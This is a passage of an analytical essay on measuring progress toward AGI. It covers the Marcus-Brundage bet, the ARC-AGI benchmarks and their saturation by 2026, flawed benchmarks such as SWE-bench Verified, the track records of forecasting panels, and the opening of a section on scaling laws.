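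Forecasters' estimates depended heavily on the rule for deciding the bet. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, the threshold he had offered Musk.

### Where the ten tasks stand in late 2026

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor graded this prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the novel-reading task. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that "approximately zero" had been solved. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have yet to rule, but he also noted that models still make things up, which the terms for films, obituaries and legal briefs forbid.

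Formalising proofs looks closest to done. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs (Scott Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The task in the bet is slightly different, because the system must formalise other people's proofs, from 20 papers in different areas, without a single failure. A proof checker also doesn't verify that a formal statement means the same as the original, and four days after OpenAI's release nobody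 had confirmed this for its statements.

The same results make the discovery task the most disputed, because the terms allow "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that Alpöge had guided the AI for months and that it could not have succeeded alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise found that people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. OpenAI's results support Brundage's side better. Leech and colleagues reported that these took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, and rated at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel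 Prize.

The book and screenplay tasks remain unmet. Marcus said only people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. *hurtling through 2026*, a progress check on another forecaster's list, rated a similar task as clearly unmet: turning one paragraph of instructions into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired human-made one.

### The reply that a pass is not understanding

After AI succeeds at a task, sceptics often say that the task never measured what mattered. Barnett said so in advance, in 2022 comments on his own offer. He wrote that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and that he expected AI to pass every milestone well before AGI. He also said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still failed at word problems and dishwashing. He would therefore have taken failure as strong evidence that AGI was far away, but success as only weak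 evidence that it was near. His modest reaction to losing was consistent with that view. However, the bet was an odd way to test the claim he was disputing, because he could learn so little from losing it.

Marcus took the opposite risk. He cannot easily dismiss a loss, because he and Brundage agreed in writing that eight of the ten would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general. He can still dismiss one or two successes, since he told Musk in 2022 that so few would not show generality. He treated the Riemann proof as one such success, comparing it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 and arguing that it relied on automatic checking, which is easy in mathematics and hard almost everywhere else. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics most. The argument fits poorly with his own list, which has included formalising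 proofs as a sign of AGI since 2022. When OpenAI released its results in October, Marcus (2026) allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward AGI, but said OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each success by naming the next thing AI cannot do. A signed list of ten tasks makes that harder, because Marcus cannot add an eleventh, but the two sides can still argue over the wording. Marcus and Brundage have already amended the terms for obituaries and proofs, and the number of extra pages a system may consult when formalising a proof is still "TBA".

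## Puzzle benchmarks built to expose what AI lacks

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people could solve and AI mostly could not. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has added a harder version each time AI began to catch up. Chollet thus made a research method of naming the next thing AI cannot do, which looks like evasion when a sceptic does it after losing an argument. By November 2026 the best models scored above 95% on all three versions.

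### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet explained the idea in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building the solution into the program. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure depends on what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the task differs from that practice (its generalisation difficulty). His full formula has weights and averages over many tasks, but for one task at a fixed level of skill it comes down to roughly

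generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

If two systems start with equal knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The "after" grids are the same except that the black squares inside the loops are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and must colour exactly the squares inside its loops. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

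Some of the puzzles could be solved without the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public contest, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples.

### What Chollet said a solution would mean

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI by showing it a few examples, for a wide range of tasks that normally take human intelligence. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he doubted that language models, or any approach that relies mainly on scale, would reach that level. He thought those methods had reached a plateau, though he said only experiment would settle it.

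In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He wrote that language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, and that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, later reported its result on that version.

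These statements are consistent because Chollet had doubted that scale alone would be enough, and o3 added a new way of training models to reason. The result counted more strongly against people who had thought AI could not solve the puzzles. Whether Chollet was wrong depends on what "present methods" covers, and someone who counted reasoning models as more of the same would conclude that he was.

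His colleague Mike Knoop goes further and argues that a jump in ARC scores is an early sign that a new technique works. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop credits reasoning models with beating the first version and the coding agents of late 2025 with beating the second. His argument is persuasive for o3, whose score came out before most people could use the model, but less so for version 2, because by then developers were aiming at the benchmark and anyone could see that coding agents were improving.

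### The scores

The second version, which ARC Prize (2025) launched that March, kept the grids but made the rules harder to combine. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The third, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, and plan. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

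| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two untrained people solved every puzzle | People could solve every game |
| Early AI results | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 0% for plain language models, single digits for reasoning models | Under 1% |
| Later results | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
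| Best by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| An example of cost | About $2,000 per puzzle (o3) | $0.20 per puzzle (a contest entry that scored 24%) | About $340 per game (GPT-6 Astra) |

The human figures for the first two versions and the contest entry come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the cost of o3 from TBPN Digest, and the 2026 scores for the first two versions from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figure of $340 per game is the $18,817 cost of GPT-6 Astra's run divided by 55, assuming the run covered the same 55 hidden games that ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes. Human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, so the model cost around 20 times as much as a person.

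Only the leading models have saturated version 3. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grids of version 2 and 2.55% on the games of version 3, so the two versions evidently measure different things.

### How much of the jump was memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the game, but at best 62.7% with the standard harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and compresses long histories.

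Press coverage compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Sol had used the standard harness, and that Astra with its reasoning turned off scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard one. An OpenAI employee estimated in the discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra* that Sol would have scored about 30% in OpenAI's harness. When both models use the same harness, the gain is from about 8% to 63% in the standard one, or from about 30% to nearly 100% in OpenAI's. Both gains are very large for two months, but some of the weakness that version 3 had exposed was poor memory between turns, and engineers could fix much of that without a better model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which Astra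 did not.

The more surprising result was Astra's efficiency, the quality by which Chollet had defined intelligence. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's own measure, it learned the games faster than people do. But that measure counts only experience gained inside the game. Chollet's formula also includes all earlier knowledge and practice in the denominator, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had practised on. Chollet had warned in February 2026 that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test.

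It is therefore hard to say how much Astra's score should change a forecast of AGI. The Decoder quoted the ARC team on the gap between people and AI: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The team also said that saturating version 3 would not prove that AGI had been achieved. These statements can both be true, but anyone who counts a low score as evidence that AGI is far away must count a high score as at least some evidence that it is near. The forum post about o3 had presented versions 2 and 3 as clear reminders that AI was not close to AGI. If so, AI's success on both within a year and a half should have shortened its author's timeline. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

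### How to read a saturation curve

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily. At first nearly every question is too hard, so the score barely moves. Then many questions come within reach at about the same time, and the score rises quickly. It levels off when only the hardest or strangest questions are left. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a test will stay hard for long.

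Converting scores to odds (the score divided by the points still missing) makes the early part of the curve easier to see. The table lists the odds for successive high scores on version 3 in the standard harness, starting at the launch in March 2026.

| Model | Score | Odds | Growth over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 3.0 times |
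| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.084 | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 | 3.9 times |

The rise from 0.5% to 1.5% looks like nothing and the rise from 30% to 63% looks like a breakthrough, but in odds they are of similar size. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". On this scale it looks more like the fourth in a series of big steps, though the last three came within eight weeks. (Scores this close to zero are noisy, and ARC Prize adjusted its prompt along the way, so the early ratios are rough.)

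Scores near the top of a benchmark are harder to interpret because the highest achievable score is often below 100%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would get about 84% on those 99 questions. ARC-AGI-1 may have a small flaw of the same kind. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from three companies, scored exactly 98.5% on it between June and November 2026, and none scored higher, although their scores on version 2 ranged from 89% to 96%. One or two disputable puzzles seem a likelier explanation than a last weakness shared by so many different models.

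SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI coding, had some flaws that lowered scores and others that raised them. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and uses the project's tests to check the model's fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after having developers screen out unfair problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

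Suppose that 15% of the tasks on such a benchmark have tests that reject correct fixes. A model scoring 80% has then solved 94% of the tasks an honest solver could, and its slow progress over the last few points has nothing to do with ability. If a later model scores 90%, it must have matched quirks that the bug report does not mention, most easily by remembering the original fix. So a plateau at 80% could be mistaken for a barrier, and a rise to 90% for progress. Someone has to read the failures to catch either mistake, because the score alone cannot reveal it.

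Those failures also help to show whether models are still making slow progress on the test or have hit a real barrier. If the failures are scattered, differ from model to model and disappear when the model tries again, the test is nearly solved. A barrier is more plausible if every company's models fail the same kind of question and more reasoning time barely helps, and more plausible still if the failures persist in a new generation of models.

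### When nobody can write the puzzle

After the o3 result, Chollet proposed that AGI will be here when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion has an advantage over any fixed benchmark because developers cannot train for a test that nobody has written yet.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that need no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers built each family from an original question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong in four tries, which guaranteed some gap at the outset.

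By the time of publication, most of the gap had closed. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The drop to 86% is less serious than it sounds, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. People averaged 96.1% on another visual test, discussed below, and at that rate a person would get four in a row right only about 85% of the time. Chollet's rule compares AI with people, so a consistency score counts against AI only if people do better under the same requirement. The 86% still matters to an employer deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised.

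The types of errors are better evidence of a gap. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on perception than on text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a far wider gap by using only tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) added 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people and again found consistent weaknesses.

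Text puzzles that expose what AI lacks have become much harder to find. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. The website's owners wrote that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck that sentence out.

By Chollet's rule, then, AGI had not arrived by late 2026. But the rule may be too strict for the question most forecasters care about. It tests whether AI is humanlike as well as general, and an AI that miscounts tangled loops might still automate AI research. The rule could also be too lenient. Benchmark makers mostly write tasks that take minutes, because long ones are expensive to check. Having two skilled people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. Researchers could run out of short puzzles that stump AI while it still failed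 at month-long projects that ordinary employees finish.

### Falling tests and new gaps

The history of ARC-AGI supports two opposite readings. One is that there is no barrier, because AI systems eventually beat every version. Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 a little over one, and version 3 about six months, half as long as Chollet had expected. The other is that AI must still lack something, because researchers have found a new gap after every success.

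The second reading has a selection problem. People who build these tests search for failures and discard the tasks AI can do, so they will find a gap as long as AI has any weakness. They are about as likely to find one if AGI is two years away as if it is thirty, so finding one is almost no evidence about timelines. Better signals are how hard they had to search, how broad the gap is, and how long it lasts once developers start working on it. On all three, the evidence from text and grid puzzles has moved towards short timelines.

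The first reading also has a problem, because the tests AI has beaten were all short, closed tasks. ARC Prize itself describes version 3 as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Success on such tests doesn't show whether the skill carries over to messy work.

The series offers more evidence on whether AGI needs new ideas. If Knoop is right, new techniques rather than larger models solved each of versions 1 and 2, which supports the sceptics who say that scale is not enough. But the techniques arrived about a year apart, which is the pace of Newman's fast scenario, so a person could accept everything Chollet said about the limits of scaling and still expect AGI soon.

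Vision is the best remaining candidate for a barrier. Researchers have documented elementary visual errors since at least 2024, through several generations of models. But the models that did so badly on tangled loops came before GPT-6, and version 3 looked just as hard to beat six months before models beat it. Testing newer models on the same images would be more useful than creating another test.

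ARC Prize is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so testing them would mean abandoning the principle that made ARC-AGI distinctive.

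## What forecasting panels predicted about AI, and what happened

Bets and benchmarks test a few people or systems, while a forecasting panel asks hundreds of people the same written questions, some about next year and some about the distant future. Once the near-term questions have resolved, we could give more weight to the AGI dates of the people who answered them well, though results from three panels suggest that this is much harder than it sounds.

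### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. After months of debate, the experts still rated the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did.

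By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about tests of AI. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
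| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts' figure for the olympiad is almost the same as the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost, and the superforecasters' figure is about a quarter of that. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the questions were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts on AI by 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four results. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

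Over all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Climate technology specialists had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. So the AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have expected their own field to move quickly, as the climate specialists did.

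Individual forecasters in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The organisers then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were spread across the range of opinion on extinction, so asking them would not have settled the argument.

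### One year of AI forecasts

The AI Digest survey for 2025 was narrower. About half of it concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and everything in it was due to resolve within a year. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through the social network X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Respondents leaned heavily towards short timelines, with half expecting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The table gives the results as Epoch AI reported them.

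| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
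| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect, though the FrontierMath one was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so combining the two groups let their errors cancel. The RE-Bench outcome is also a little uncertain, because it is based on one model's attempts at five of the seven problems.

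On Cybench, some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking skills would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents predicted higher scores than the models achieved. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores down, because it estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. But given the OpenAI audit described in the previous section, flawed questions may explain some of the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

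The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct base of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Those ranges contained it 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

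Respondents' errors about AI's wider effects went in both directions. They overestimated public concern, but they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and OpenAI did raise it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in that earlier contest underestimated benchmark progress and slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the second error was small enough to be due to chance.

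Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later scored +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large would arise about 39% of the time even if the groups were equally skilled.

The individual rankings are just as mixed. Cotra, whose median forecast in 2023 was 13 years, came third. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo, whose median was 4 years, came 41st of 413 but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. His colleague Larsen came 16th. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

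The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, suggested that the world was "naively" roughly on track for human-level machines in 2030, the respondents' median date, because their benchmark forecasts were about right. But the respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The 2026 survey stopped accepting forecasts on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises people's speed or output. Most of its questions cannot be resolved until the year ends.

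### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks largely the same people questions every month and repeats some questions later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that this may help identify which experts update well on new evidence. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

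The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive and how AI's time horizon will grow. The panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

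| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

AGI here meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed. Critics had disputed this form of question in an earlier wave.

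The year 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Experts put half of the probability in that case before 2050, so their overall chance of AGI by then is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By the same calculation it is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median chance and the median year may come from different people.)

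A date 24 years away also fits the historical tendency, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. The paper leaves open whether the recent shortening of researchers' forecasts reflects real learning or continues that tendency. By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast in November that an AI able to replace the best human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a narrower achievement than AGI as the panel defined it, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years unless one thinks automated researchers would speed up AI progress very little.

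The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and only about 20 minutes below the experts'.

The experts' answers also imply that they expected progress to slow sharply. If the horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, it doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The experts' median date was 2030, which would require the horizon to take more than two years to double after the end of 2026. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a median date allows for the possibility that progress stalls. The superforecasters expected a milder slowdown.

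Panelists seem to be slowly raising their expectations of AI. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average started lower and rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, about three-quarters of these people stayed within a point of their first answer.

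The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the next two waves give no new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits. In the survey for the second report, which ended on 7 July, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. This suggests that many experts who accept fast progress in AI still expect the economy to change slowly.

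All of these answers predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In the panel's second wave, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. (These are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize.) OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

### How the panel's forecasts are doing

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a member of the panel, is an early comparison of 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above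 average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. However, Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the most, and AI experts were closer to the truth. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

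The scorecard's timing favours its conclusion, because a forecast for December can be proved too low by April but cannot be proved too high until December is over. The FrontierMath result is too large for timing to explain, but a fair count of hits and misses is possible only after the deadlines. The 2022 tournament has a similar problem. Its olympiad question was about the year an AI would first win gold, so if none had won, the question would probably still be open and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their doubts.

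### Whose long-term view to trust

The 2022 tournament measured forecasting skill poorly, which weakens its zero correlation as evidence against the original hope. Fewer than a quarter of its questions had resolved. Many of those that had were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that barely moved, which is partly why the simple rules did so well. Someone who expects little to change will score well on such questions whether or not they understand AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore concluded only that short-run accuracy gives limited evidence "so far" about whose long-term views are most credible.

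A rough calculation shows how much the tournament could have missed. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about the long run would then show up as

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

which would be hard to tell from nothing. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link and poor evidence against a modest one.

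Most of the numbers in the AI Digest survey changed a great deal in a year, so it avoids the problem of slow-moving questions. But 90% of its respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so its "later" group was mostly people who expected them in the 2030s. We can infer little from the two groups' similar scores about whether someone like Erdil, with a median of about 2045, would have done better or worse.

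On questions about AI capability, forecasters who expected more progress have tended to be more accurate. The experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI questions in 2022, and Todd beat most of his fellow panelists. The volunteers in the AI Digest survey had forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while most of LEAP's members, answering months later, expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. This favours short timelines somewhat, but it only compares groups on a few related tests during unusually fast progress. In a slower period, the same high expectations would have made their forecasts less accurate, as happened on RE-Bench.

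Better records would not settle what a test result means for AGI. METR (2025) reported that experts and superforecasters agreed in advance that AI beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would not tell them much, because many already expected it by 2027. It happened in 2025. They said they would learn more if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. If that happened, their median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would rise, but only to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

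Skill on one kind of question may also not carry over to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats this as an open problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions but may do worse on less traditional ones. The date of AGI is a very untraditional question. Nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly, and the trend extrapolation that succeeds on short-term questions cannot establish whether present trends lead to AGI.

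The panels may be more useful for finding shared errors than for choosing a person to trust. If most forecasters keep underestimating AI's capabilities, anyone whose date for AGI depends on those forecasts should move it earlier, whatever their rank, though how far depends on their reasons. Suppose an expert says 2050 because they expect growth in the time horizon to slow sharply soon. An 80% horizon of eight hours by late 2027 would be a clear sign that it had not slowed, which would undermine their reason for that date. An expert who shares Erdil's doubts about benchmarks could accept the same result without changing their date much.

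The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, allowing the first test of whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with any particular view of the long run. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

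## Departures from scaling laws

In giving a late date for AGI, the expert panel seemed to assume that fast trends would soon slow. The most mathematically exact of these trends is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a language model's error from its size, training data or computing power. If new models began to show higher error than the formula predicts, that might be an early sign that present methods were reaching their limits. In late 2024 many people thought this was happening.

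### What the law predicts

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its prediction error is called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that token. A probability of 10% gives a value of 2.3, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69.

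Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
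- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training on a limited sample of text.

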